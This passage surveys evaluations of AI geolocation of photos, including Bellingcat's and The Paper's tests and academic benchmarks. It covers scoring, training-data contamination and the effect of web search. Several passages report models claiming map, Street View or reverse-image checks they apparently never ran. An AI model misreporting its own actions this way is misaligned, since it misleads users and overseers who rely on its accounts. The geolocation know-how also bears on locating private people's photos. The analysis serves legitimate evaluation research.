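Bellingcat ran the fourth round in response to Anthropic's September 2026 claim that its models were close to superhuman at locating outdoor photos. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) used 52 photos that had never been on the internet and were harder to locate than those in earlier rounds. Each model had to give a single set of coordinates, so it couldn't offer a second guess, as o3 did for Willison when it named Cambria and then Half Moon Bay.

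The models came from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral families, along with Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Postma and Ramalho added two specialized tools. GeoSeer is a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP is an older kind of model that matches a picture directly to coordinates without writing text. GeoCLIP can't run a program or query a search engine, so it is a useful reference point for geolocation from pixels alone.

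Besides the GeoGuessr score, the investigators used their own measure, the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the guess's distance from the true location. Each tenfold reduction in that distance raises the score by the same amount, whether the guess was off by the width of a country or by one street.

| Improvement in a guess | Gain in GeoGuessr score | Gain on a logarithmic scale |
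|---|---|---|
| From 500 km to 50 km | 1,258 points | One step |
| From 50 km to 5 km | 148 points | One step |
| From 5 km to 500 m | 15 points | One step |

The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Suppose one model misses two photos by 50 km each, while another misses the first by 1 km and the second by 1,000 km. The first model has the higher average GeoGuessr score, about 4,835 points against 3,778. On a logarithmic scale the second model does slightly better, because its errors average about 32 km, compared with 50 km for the first. The first model is better for someone who wants to know roughly where a photo comes from, but an investigator who can check each answer against satellite pictures may prefer the second, because one of its guesses leaves only a small area to search.

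Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. Several models placed at least ten of the 52 photos (19%) within 1 km, and the leading ones placed more than half within 25 km. o3 had placed about 30% within 25 km on Goedecke's public photos and on the private photos from Alexander and his reader. The photos were different, but Bellingcat had deliberately chosen difficult ones, so the higher share is fairly good evidence of progress.

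The exact shares are less certain. Placing ten of 52 photos within 1 km is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 32%. A lead of two or three photos over another model could easily disappear with a new set of photos.

Missing answers complicate the lower part of the ranking. GeoSeer's fast mode declined four photos as unsuitable for geolocation, Mistral's model declined one, Kimi gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one. If a missing answer counts as zero, GeoSeer's four refusals would lower its average GeoGuessr score by up to 385 points.

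Unpublished photos can still contain GPS tags, but the results provide some evidence on whether the models used them. A model that copied the tags would place every tagged photo within a few metres of the right spot. Postma and Ramalho found that no model was close to perfect at identifying the exact spot, and even the best ones placed many photos more than 25 km away. GPS tags can't explain that pattern, though a few tagged photos could have raised the share placed within 1 km.

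Web search would leave no such trace in the distances, because a model that recognizes a street and one that looks up a bakery on it would both end up within 1 km. The share within 25 km is probably the safer measure of visual inference, because a model usually has to know the region before a search becomes useful. Bellingcat is developing a set of skills and tools for general AI agents, and its experiments with them gave promising early improvements, which suggests that tools can matter.

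Postma and Ramalho conclude that people are still necessary. The leading models could narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions. But an investigation or a military strike depends on finding the exact building, so a guess 5 km away is only a starting point.

### Where the four rounds can't be compared

Bellingcat changed the photos, the question and the scoring over the four rounds, so the results, from Bing's imaginary bridge to Claude's top scores, are not directly comparable.

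| Round | Photos | Question | Marking | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Street scenes in Edmonton and Ottawa | Exact coordinates, with city and date given | Case by case | Neither chatbot reliable |
| June 2025 | 25 staff holiday photos | Where the photo was taken | Ranking, with Google Lens as baseline | o4-mini-high |
| August 2025 | 20 of the same photos | Where the photo was taken | 0 to 10 for accuracy and detail | Google AI Mode |
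| October 2026 | 52 harder photos | One set of coordinates | GeoGuessr score and Mean Log Score | Claude Opus and Fable, Gemini 4 Argon |

The 2023 round was easier because the chatbots knew the city, but harder because they had to find the exact corner. It was also a series of conversations in which Kovtun kept giving hints, and it produced no score to compare with later ones. It did show that Bing and Bard were poor at reading pictures, since they mistook the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's logo for those of Netflix, Stack Overflow and Adobe.

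The June and August 2025 tests are the most comparable pair, since the August test reused the surviving photos from June. Even so, a chatbot led in June and a search product led in August.

Almost everything about the test changed between August 2025 and October 2026, including the scoring. An answer of "Noordwijk beach" would earn a high mark on the first scale, while the second asks for a point on the map and measures its distance from the correct location. Claude rose from last place in June 2025 to the top group, which is too big a change for the scoring alone to explain, though some of it may have come from a greater willingness to answer. Postma and Ramalho's list of tools does not include Google Lens, so it is unclear how many of the 52 places a plain image search would have found. Other researchers, including Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World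 Image Geolocation*, have also tested models on photos from outside any public dataset, but they used different pictures.

### Ten photos and six tools at The Paper

A month after Bellingcat's fourth round, fact-checkers at The Paper, a news site in Shanghai, ran a smaller test prompted by the same claim from Anthropic. They describe it in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), whose title means roughly "Has AI geolocation already surpassed humans?". They used ten photos from colleagues' phones, taken in ten countries, including Sweden, Kenya, Chile and Thailand. They removed the coordinates from the files and gave every tool the same prompt.

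The testers worked in China, which was not one of the ten countries, so knowing their location would not have helped the tools. If the testers removed only the coordinates, the files may still have contained the time zone, which o3 once used to narrow down the location of a Hacker News user's photo. One of the six tools, the open-source program Geo-Sleuth, first extracts any EXIF data it can find and then runs a reverse image search.

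The fact-checkers had turned on web search for DeepSeek, and ChatGPT also used it. For a photo of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a jetty and found a 2023 government decree that mentions a jetty, a promenade and a boathouse at Porvenir Bay. Gemini started from a lens-shaped cloud, which it interpreted as a sign of moist wind crossing mountains near the sea. The fact-checkers thought search worked well when a picture contained man-made structures, but warned that after a wrong first guess it tends to find support for that guess.

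The free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-6, had a median distance error of 0.39 km. Geo-Sleuth, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had a median error of 0.63 km. Each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. Gemini's median error was 259 km and DeepSeek's was 420 km, and each placed five photos within 25 km.

These medians make the gap look far bigger than it was. With ten photos, the median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest errors. DeepSeek's fifth was under 25 km, so its sixth was more than 800 km. One more guess within 25 km would have brought its median down from 420 km to under 25 km. One or two photos therefore account for the difference between a median of a few hundred metres and one of several hundred kilometres, and The Paper cautions that it ran each photo only once.

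The ranking by GeoGuessr points was different again. GeoSeer came first and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, came second. Both were less precise than ChatGPT on most pictures, but they had fewer very large misses, which lose the most points.

The article also compares ChatGPT's median with 151 km for GeoGuessr's Champion players. Those players located Street View scenes in a game that forbids looking things up, while ChatGPT had phone photos and a search engine. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is better than they are at working out a location from what is visible in an image.

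Some of the models' accounts of their methods were as doubtful as Bing's in 2023. Several models reported using mapping tools, but when the fact-checkers asked afterwards, ChatGPT responded that it had not matched the terrain in Google Earth.

Before the test, the fact-checkers rated each photo's difficulty from 1 to 10. They gave a 1 to a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a visible bus stop sign, and a 10 to a bare road near Lake Turkana in Kenya. The Los Angeles photo ranked only seventh in the tools' combined points, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a Spanish scene rated 5, which all six placed within 1 km, with an average error of about 140 metres. Testers who choose hard photos by eye, as Bellingcat did in 2026, may therefore end up with photos that are hard for people but vary in difficulty for models.

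## Academic test sets and photos that models may have trained on

Bellingcat's largest private set has 52 photos. Academic researchers usually want hundreds or thousands, and they often take them from sets that have been public for years. A model could have memorized some of these photos during training. Many researchers warn that this may inflate results, but few have measured by how much.

### From Flickr to the test set

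Two of the most widely used test sets, Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k, come from the photo-sharing website Flickr. *Leveraging EfficientNet and Contrastive Learning for Accurate Global-scale Location Estimation* (2021) describes their origins. Im2GPS3k has 3,000 photos from the same collection as an older test, Im2GPS, whose makers picked 237 photos by hand because they looked possible to locate. YFCC4k has 4,000 photos from YFCC100M, a public archive of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos. The two larger sets are harder than the original because nobody filtered them by hand. Many specialized geolocation models train on MP16, a set of several million photos that also comes from YFCC100M.

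On Flickr, a photo's location often appears in its metadata or tags. About 48 million items in the archive have coordinates, and every item has a user ID and an upload time, according to *Multi-modal Geolocation Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Location Sensitive Image Retrieval and Tagging* (2020) reports that 78% of the archive's images had place names among their tags. A photo might be tagged "sydney", "beach", "sand" and "dog". A model that trains on the photo and its tags can learn the location without GPS data.

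These sets are still in use. *HoloGeo* (2026) reports results on Im2GPS, Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k. *Not Where You Think* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 525 photos, but 319 of them (61%) come from Im2GPS3k and YFCC26k, a larger sample from the same archive as YFCC4k, and only 46 are the researchers' own.

### Warnings without measurements

*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench, partly because Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k "may have been incorporated" into the training data of language models. *GeoArena* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the same concern about fixed test sets in general. *LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) stated that leaked photos inflate results, but it cited two earlier papers for this and didn't test it.

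None of the three groups estimated how many test photos were in a chatbot's training data, or how much this raised its score. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders can't check it for the photos. For general chatbots, the warning is therefore mostly an assumption, though a reasonable one given how long the photos have been online.

Li, Xiao and colleagues built CCL-Bench, a set of 300 photos from China, and used it to test two small models that other researchers had fine-tuned for geolocation. The models placed 13% and 21% of the photos within 25 km, compared with 40% to 60% on public benchmarks such as Im2GPS3k. Li, Xiao and colleagues concluded from this indirect evidence that the models' fine-tuning data overlapped substantially with the older benchmarks.

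That may be right, but the photos could also just be harder to locate. Many models were trained on fewer pictures of China than of Europe or North America, and CCL-Bench includes farmland and close-ups of buildings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed only about 40% of the photos within 25 km of the correct location. A model could also have trained on the new photos, since they came from a section of the Chinese website Tuxun where users upload pictures and other players work out the locations.

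*GEO-Detective* (2025) acknowledges the risk but argues that it doesn't affect the main comparison, between a plain model and an agent built on the same model, because any contamination would help both equally. But if the plain model already recalls 20 of 100 photos, the agent can improve on only the other 80, and its advantage will look smaller than it would on new photos. Contamination could also inflate the absolute scores, which readers need to judge how well a model would do on their own pictures.

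### Two cases where the training data are known

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI searched the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, for copies of the photos in 35 test sets. The largest overlap was with Country211, which tests whether a model can name the country where a photo was taken. The search found copies of 21.5% of its test photos. Country211 comes from the same Flickr archive as YFCC4k, and CLIP had trained on part of that archive.

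The researchers then compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole set with its accuracy on the photos that had no copy in the training data. The difference was only 0.2 percentage points. Since about a fifth of the photos had copies, CLIP must have done about one point better on those than on the rest:

0.2 / 0.215 ≈ 0.9

So CLIP had trained on these photos but had hardly learned where they were taken. The researchers found that the text accompanying the copies often didn't mention the location. They also cautioned that they couldn't check how many copies the search had missed among 400 million training images, and that the photos with copies might have been harder or easier than the others.

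This is the best evidence that contamination can be widespread and still have little effect on scores. The result may not apply to a chatbot from 2026, which has far more capacity to memorize and may have trained on whole web pages, including tags, comments and album titles. But it does show that finding a test photo in the training data doesn't prove that the score is inflated.

*X Marks the Spot* (2026) measured how far each test photo was from the nearest location in several training sets. For Im2GPS3k and a version of MP16, the median distance was 81 metres. For YFCC4k it was 4 metres, and with a training set of 44 million photos from the archive it was less than one metre.

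The researchers had removed the test photos from that larger training set using their Flickr ID numbers. *SpotAgent* (2026) similarly describes YFCC4k as "strictly disjoint" from the training set. Even when the two sets share no files, almost every test photo can still have a training photo from the same spot.

The table shows how this proximity affects the share of guesses within 1 km. DIG is the researchers' model.

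| Model and training photos | Im2GPS3k | YFCC4k |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet, 126 million from the web | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| GeoCLIP, 4.7 million from Flickr | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| GeoRanker, 4.1 million from Flickr, which it also searches for matches | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| DIG, 4.1 million from Flickr | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| DIG, 44 million from Flickr | 20.2% | 30.1% |
| DIG, the same 44 million for ten times as many steps | 21.9% | 41.9% |

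YFCC4k is harder than Im2GPS3k for PlaNet and GeoCLIP, and at the 2,500 km threshold it is harder for every model in the table. But within 1 km, GeoRanker and the DIG versions with more training do much better on YFCC4k than on Im2GPS3k. Adding 40 million photos from the archive raised DIG's result by 12.6 points on YFCC4k and only 2.9 on Im2GPS3k. Training for longer on the same photos added 11.8 more points on YFCC4k and 1.7 on Im2GPS3k. A general improvement in reading scenes should have helped on both sets, so the extra gain on YFCC4k probably comes from training photos taken at almost exactly the same spots.

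Some of those neighbouring photos will be near copies, such as two pictures that one person took a few seconds apart. Others will be strangers' pictures of the same square, from which a model can gain only place knowledge. Distance alone can't separate the two, but the user IDs in the archive could. Removing a test photo by its ID leaves the rest of the user's album in the training data, which matters because the 2017 work on the archive found that information from a user's other photos improved location estimates. Keeping all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set would remove most of the near copies and leave the place knowledge.

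Nobody outside the companies can make these measurements for GPT, Claude or Gemini. An outsider could still look for signs of recall, for instance by asking a model for a test photo's Flickr title or photographer, neither of which is visible in the scene. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the page, but a wrong one would prove little, because the model could have memorized the town without the other details.

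### The three sets in IMAGEO-Bench

Li, Yu and colleagues tested ten models on three new test sets. They ran the models through the developers' APIs, without GPS metadata or access to outside services. This setup also excluded account context. The table shows the results for o3.

| Set | Source | Photos | Right city | Median distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets in 123 countries | Mapillary and KartaView, public archives of street pictures | 6,152 | 42.0% | 8.2 km |
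| Businesses and sights in the United States | Pictures by Google Maps users | 2,929 | 23.9% | 214.3 km |
| Private photos | The researchers | 220 | 60.8% | 0.9 km |

Only the private photos were unseen. The other two sets are new selections of public pictures, which any developer could have included in its training data. They protect against a model that has learned Im2GPS3k as a test set, but not against one that has trained on the web in general. (The paper gives the private set as 220 photos, but its own breakdown by scene type adds up to 270.)

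All ten models did best on the private photos, where they should have done worst if memorization were the main influence on the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error was 0.7 km on the private photos and 4.2 km on the public street scenes. This doesn't rule out contamination of the public photos, because the private ones may have been much easier. Urban scenes, which models find easier, made up only 55% of the private set, compared with 71% of the street scenes. But researchers who photograph what interests them may well capture more recognizable places than a camera on a car does.

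Li, Yu and colleagues published their data, including the private photos, in 2025. In October 2026, *GeoCloak* (2026) used these photos and described them as "truly unseen". That was true for the models of mid-2025, but a model that finished training in 2026 could have learned them.

*GeoSearch* (2026) describes a system that compares a photo with a database of pictures whose locations are known. Because the usual databases and test sets all come from Flickr, its developers built their database from Mapillary. This keeps near copies of the test photos out of the database. However, the system uses Gemini 2.0 Flash for the final reasoning, and that model, like any other, may have trained on Flickr photos.

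Jia and colleagues avoid a fixed test set. On their GeoArena website, people upload their own photos, read anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. New photos protect well against memorization, as long as people don't upload pictures they found online. But the voters may not know where a photo was taken, and they judge the quality of the reasoning rather than the distance error. The small open model Gemma 3 12B ranked above GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, though the margins of error overlapped. GeoArena's ranking is a poor substitute for measured distances, because in GeoRC the models whose explanations were closest to the experts' weren't the most accurate.

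### Whether a Street View frame can be unseen

In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used public images but argued that the models they tested had almost certainly not seen them. They chose cities with more than 50,000 people from six continents, picked a random point within 10 km of each, and requested a Street View image facing in a random direction. Because Street View stitches together billions of images, they put the chance that a model had already seen a particular view at "near zero".

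This is convincing for an exact copy of the frame but less so for a near copy. Each test image covers 90 degrees. If a training set contained just one other 90-degree image from the same camera position, facing in a random direction, there would be a 50% chance that the two images overlapped and a 25% chance that they shared at least half of their view. Images from the next few camera positions along the road would show many of the same buildings from slightly different angles.

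This matters more if a developer trained its model on many Street View images. People post few pictures of random streets on the edges of medium-sized cities, so a model trained on ordinary web pages has probably seen very few of these places. Google owns the whole Street View archive and could have trained Gemini on it, though there is no public evidence that it did.

The results suggest that recall was rare at the time. A model that remembered where a frame came from would normally name the right city. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 16 models, did so for 14% of the images, with a median error of 183 km, so recall can explain its answers for at most about that share of images, and probably far fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right city for only 9% and had a median error of 287 km, which would be unlikely if it remembered Street View in detail. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may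 remember more.

Random sampling also guards against contamination better than using popular game maps does. GeoBench, which Epoch AI tracks, takes its images from five GeoGuessr community maps, including "A Community World" and "A Varied World". Players reuse these maps and may post screenshots of the locations with the answers. The benchmark uses about 100 images from each map, though some of the more expensive models received as few as 20. Epoch AI's description mentions no check for contamination.

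### One hundred private photos, or forty-one

To avoid memorized images, Di Gisi and colleagues used 100 unpublished photos that they or people they knew had taken in 13 European countries and Mexico. The researchers tested nine models with four versions of the question and gave them no metadata. Gemini 3 Pro did best, identifying the exact place in 66% of cases, a location within 50 km in 78% and the right country in 93%.

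Di Gisi and colleagues counted a guess as "exact" if it got the city or a more precise place right. A guess of the right city could be 10 km off, so the 66% isn't comparable with the share of photos that Bellingcat's models placed within 1 km.

The percentages also suggest that the results come from fewer than 100 photos. A test on 100 photos can produce any whole percentage, but the possible results with 41 photos are about 2.4 points apart, such as 63%, 66% and 68%. Di Gisi and colleagues report 108 percentages, and 105 of them match a fraction of 41 rounded to the nearest whole percent. The other three are all 58%, which is what 24 out of 41 (58.5%) becomes if the decimals are cut off instead of rounded. A test on 100 photos would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. Di Gisi and colleagues say they removed a substantial number of photos to protect people's privacy,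 so 41 may be what was left.

The smaller number makes the results less certain:

| Photos | Correct | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 (66%) | 56% to 75% |
| 41 | 27 (66%) | 51% to 78% |

With either number, Gemini 3 Pro probably got more than half of the places right, but the comparisons between models and prompts are less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro with the simplest prompt, 66% to 63%, would be a single photo. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 27% to 32% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Di Gisi and colleagues call this a new peak, but the improvement would be two photos.

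The private photos in IMAGEO-Bench provide some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 59% of them, close to its 63% on Di Gisi's photos, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 50% and 51%. But Llama 4 Maverick did much worse on Di Gisi's photos, with 27% compared with 41% on IMAGEO-Bench's, so the agreement doesn't hold for every model.

Even when test photos are unpublished, a model can also use what it learned about a place from other photos. Di Gisi and colleagues describe their scenes as non-iconic, but their examples include the island of Holbox in Mexico, the main park in Milan and a well-known pair of beaches on Corfu. Their clues for the Holbox photo include wooden posts "often photographed in this exact spot". Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data did not include that photo, but it probably included others of the same posts.

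Di Gisi and colleagues also describe Gemini checking its clues against maps and Street View when it had to alternate between observations and conclusions, but they mention no tools that would have made this possible. The checks probably never happened, like the Google Maps search that the same model reported in GeoRC. If Gemini did have web access, the photos did not test visual inference alone.

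### What a gap between public and private photos implies

A tester who has both public and unpublished photos can estimate how many of the public ones a model has memorized. Suppose that the model gets 40% of the public photos right and 30% of the unpublished ones. Suppose also that it always places a memorized photo correctly and that the two sets are otherwise equally hard. If m is the memorized share of the public photos, then:

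0.40 = m + (1 − m) × 0.30

m = (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14

So the model would have memorized about 14 of every 100 public photos. It would have located about four of those correctly anyway, so the score rises by only ten points.

The estimate depends heavily on the two sets being equally hard. The table shows how the estimate from the same results would change with the share of the public set that the model could have got right without any memory of the photos.

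| Public photos it could place without memory | Implied memorized share |
|---|---|
| 25% | 20% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 35% | 8% |
| 40% | None |

In the last row, the public photos are just easier, so the ten-point gap is not evidence of memorization. This is quite plausible, because public collections often favour famous places. The assumption can fail badly. Applying the formula to o3's IMAGEO-Bench results on the street scenes and the private photos gives a memorized share of minus 48%.

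Small photo sets also make the gap less certain. With 200 photos in each set, a ten-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points either way. With 200 public photos and 41 private ones, the margin is about 16 points, so the true gap could easily be zero.

A better comparison would use photos that differ only in whether they have been online. A tester could ask photographers for pairs of pictures from the same trips, one published and one not, and check whether the model does better on the published ones. A tester could also compare photos posted on one website before and after the model's training cutoff. The post-cutoff check in Anthropic's 2026 test is based on this idea. Di Gisi and colleagues had no matching set of public photos, so their 66% is evidence of how well Gemini does on new photos but not of how much memorization helps it on old ones.

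### Training on the task

Training can also improve a model's score on a test whose photos it has never seen. In comments that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, Daniel Kang argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many GeoGuessr-style tasks. Developers look for problems whose answers a program can check, and the distance between a guess and a known location is easy to calculate. Kang also pointed out that specialized systems with enough data have beaten people at many tasks since AlphaGo did so at the board game Go in 2016. Stanford students had already built a system that beat a professional GeoGuessr player. He concluded that o3's skill shouldn't change anyone's opinion of AI very much.

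Scott Alexander found this plausible but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models on another benchmark, DeepGuessr, though he expected the two to have had less of this kind of training. Results on the private photos in IMAGEO-Bench support his point, since GPT-4.1 named the right city for 60.0% of them and o3 for 60.8%. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4.1 trained on either.

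o3's behaviour offered another hint. One tester uploaded five landscape photos with only the unfinished sentence "This picture was taken", and for three of them o3 set about working out the location. The tester took this as a sign that o3 had trained on the task. Another user got the same three out of five with the same photos and words, but none out of five with "Here is a picture". The original wording practically invites a place or a date, and the smaller GPT-4o mini reacted to it in a similar way. After 175 further trials with o4-mini, in which the wording again made a large difference, the tester suggested that the models might just be trying to write a caption. The trials are therefore weak evidence of special training.

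Even if Kang is right, training on the task isn't a shortcut like memorizing an image. A model that can place a new photo from its road markings and vegetation after training on a million street scenes is using visual inference, much as Sam Patterson does after studying flashcards. Unpublished photos remain a fair test of that skill. But a high score would be weaker evidence of a general ability to reason about pictures, because it might reflect practice at this one task.

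The two problems can still occur together. Street View is an obvious source of training images for geolocation, and many benchmarks also take their test images from it. A developer that used millions of Street View locations to train a model in geolocation could have included some of the test locations by accident.

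## Tests that allow web search and measure what it adds

A model with web search may find a test photo online even if the photo was not in its training data. Testers can run the same photos with and without search to measure how much it adds to the score.

### Confirming a guess, looking up a clue, finding the photo

Sometimes a search only confirms a guess that the model has already made from the scene. This is probably what happened when o3 looked up an Austrian taxi firm in its match against Sam Patterson, because o3 gave nearly the same answer without the search. Such a search can still improve a score if the model can name the place but not give its exact coordinates.

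A search can also turn a clue into an address. Li, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a phone number on a shop sign. A model can read the number but often can't recall where it comes from, and may name a plausible but wrong place. Some signs narrow the location much more than others. A McDonald's sign suggests little more than a commercial area, while the shop name Bainian Yili points to Beijing and its surroundings.

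Clues can also be visual. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to zoom in on photos and to search by image and by text. Given a photo of a round stone structure, the model classified it as a sundial or another astronomical instrument and ran an image search. The results named Jantar Mantar, an observatory in Jaipur, India, and a text search then returned its coordinates.

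Finally, a search may return the test photo itself, with a caption that names the place. The Jaipur case shows no sign of this. The test photo came from Flickr, but none of the ten image results did. The answer was also 3.4 km from the recorded location, whereas coordinates copied from the photo's page would have matched it.

If a model finds the test photo online, the result is invalid even as a measure of search-assisted skill, because a new photo would not be online to find. Using search to confirm guesses and look up clues is part of that skill, so a test that openly allows search can count it. But any of these three uses of search can raise a score that the tester reports as visual inference alone.

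### Street View and Google Lens in February 2025

In an early comparison of this kind, Jay and colleagues tested models on 1,602 single Street View images from 88 countries, then gave some of the models tools and retested those models on 319 of the images. The scores are now mainly of historical interest.

With the Street View tool, a model could turn or tilt the camera at the same spot and request another picture. It made five guesses, with a new view between guesses. With the Google Lens tool, it made one guess, received the titles, links and thumbnails of the top ten image search results, and guessed again.

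| Model and tool | Mean error, first to last guess | Median error, first to last guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Street View | 861 to 619 km | 226 to 140 km |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Street View | 1,378 to 995 km | 394 to 255 km |
| GPT-4o mini with Street View | 1,528 to 1,309 km | 444 to 434 km |
| GPT-4o with Google Lens | 793 to 1,470 km | 197 to 368 km |

The paper's abstract reports that tools reduced the distance error by up to 30.6%. That figure is for Claude's mean error, but the averages in the paper's results give a reduction of 27.8%. The improvement came from letting the model look around, which gives it more of the scene to interpret but is still visual inference. The only tool that searched the web nearly doubled GPT-4o's error.

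Jay and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results misled the model. This is plausible, because few web pages show such random streets, and Lens will return pictures of similar streets elsewhere. GPT-4o could have ignored these results and repeated its first guess. Lens did much better on holiday photos from Bellingcat's staff, where it beat most of the chatbots.

The Lens experiment may have been faulty. After the search, GPT-4o named the right country for only 3.7% of images, down from 80.4%, yet half of its guesses were still within 368 km of the true location. These results are hard to reconcile unless many answers had a missing or badly formatted country name. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Lens makes guesses worse, but it gives no sign that Lens helps with random street scenes.

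Newer models gain even more from exploring a scene. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) let models turn and move through Street View at 1,200 locations in 100 cities, with no web search. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 118.5 km with four fixed views and 5 km when it could explore for up to eight steps. A large gain from "tools" may therefore be unrelated to search.

### EarthWhere: countries and streets

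*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) presents EarthWhere, a benchmark that tests location at two scales. The country task has 500 panoramas, each with four possible countries, most of them neighbours. Qian and colleagues used two open models to filter out pictures with flags, distinctive lettering or other easy clues. The street task has 310 frames from videos on YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site. In the videos, people work out where a picture was taken and then reveal the answer.

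About half of the street answers are coordinates, and the rest are place names. For a place name, a model earns credit for each level it gets right, starting with the largest area and stopping at the first mistake. For a street in China, when a hint has already given the country, the five levels are province, city, county, town and street. A model that gets the province and city right but the county wrong scores 2/5.

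A separate score measures whether the model's reasoning used the visible clues that the video maker relied on. Qian and colleagues weight each clue by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the clue adds over every order in which someone could receive the clues. Suppose that the script on a sign would support an answer worth 0.2 on its own, a shop name would support one worth 0.4, and the two together would support a perfect answer:

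weight of the script = ½ × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.4

weight of the shop name = ½ × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6

A model that used only the shop name would then get a reasoning score of 0.6. The reasoning score correlated only weakly with the answer score, between 0.12 and 0.39 depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the test, but it also proposed the clues, estimated their values and judged the answers. Human volunteers checked the clues, and Gemini's marks agreed well with human marks for three other models, but Qian and colleagues report no such comparison for Gemini's own answers.

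On the country task, web search lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2%, so if the average covers the six models tested with and without search, the other five gained slightly on average. In one scene, GPT-4o correctly chose Chile without search, citing the trees and fences, but with search it described a flat, dry landscape and chose Argentina.

Search had a clearer effect on the street task. The table covers the YouTube frames with coordinates as the answer, 93 to 96 frames per model.

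| Model | Within 1 km, without search | Within 1 km, with search | Within 200 km, without search | Within 200 km, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1% | 65.6% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 63.5% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 81.3% |
| o3 | 54.7% | 55.2% | 84.2% | 74.0% |
| o4-mini | 27.1% | 52.7% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 47.4% | 82.1% | 81.1% |

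On average, search raised the share of guesses within 1 km by almost ten percentage points and lowered the share within 200 km by more than two. It helped models find the exact spot once they had the right area, but it led some, especially o3, to the wrong region. The weakest model without search, o4-mini, gained the most. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 31 points to 18, so a test with search measures differences in place knowledge less well.

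Search brought no such gain on the 47 Bilibili frames with coordinates, which are mostly from China. Models typically placed only one or two of them within 1 km, with or without search. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sources to the models' weaker knowledge of China, though the Bilibili frames may also be harder.

The results for place names are less stable. Qian and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.5% from search, but only 26 of these frames come from YouTube. On those, search raised o3's score by ten points at high reasoning effort and lowered it by seven at low effort. The average gain across the three OpenAI reasoning models and all three effort levels was 1.4 points.

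Searching can also make a model more confident in a mistake. Qian and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro access to Google Search and asked it to locate a 1950s photo of a beach on the Sussex coast in England. The model first considered Belgium, then listed searches for old pictures of Ostend and wrote that reverse image searches "confirm" the photo was from there, about 250 km from the true location. It may never have run the reverse image searches.

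### LocationAgent: reasoning in the model, facts from tools

LocationAgent, which Li, Xiao and colleagues published in January 2026, separates the facts a model has stored from the evidence it retrieves. One part of the system, the Reasoner, decides what to check next. The Executor runs the check with image search, text search, text recognition or a regional knowledge base. The Recorder keeps track of the evidence and the remaining candidates. After each new piece of evidence e, the system keeps only the places that fit it:

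new candidates = {places in the old candidates that are consistent with e}

In one example, the system combined an old-style bridge, some readable text and a group of industrial buildings to narrow the location to Shanghai. The Reasoner used stored knowledge to decide which clues mattered, but it was instructed not to answer without retrieved evidence.

Li, Xiao and colleagues then removed the search tools and ran the system again on the 300 Chinese photos of CCL-Bench.

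| Version | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 54.3% | 82.0% | 84.7% |
| Without text search | 36.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| Without image search | 21.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| Without any tools | 2.0% | 47.7% | 58.0% |

Removing image search hurt performance far more than removing text search. The version with only text search even named the right city less often than the version without tools. Li, Xiao and colleagues explain that the text-search version wrote vague queries, such as one for cities with very tall skyscrapers, and could not make an educated guess instead. Forbidding a model to answer from place knowledge can therefore make it less accurate.

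The full 52-point difference within 1 km overstates the effect of search. The results without tools are identical to those of the base model, Seed-1.6-Vision, so the last row shows the effect of removing the agent's whole method along with search. The choice of photos also favours search. They come from Tuxun, where players can use the web, and the researchers kept only photos that people had managed to locate.

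Some of the reported results also contradict each other. LocationAgent's coordinates were in the right city for every photo, and its city names always matched its coordinates, yet only 84.7% of the city names were right. The drop after removing image search is large enough that some errors wouldn't erase it, but the perfect scores deserve little weight.

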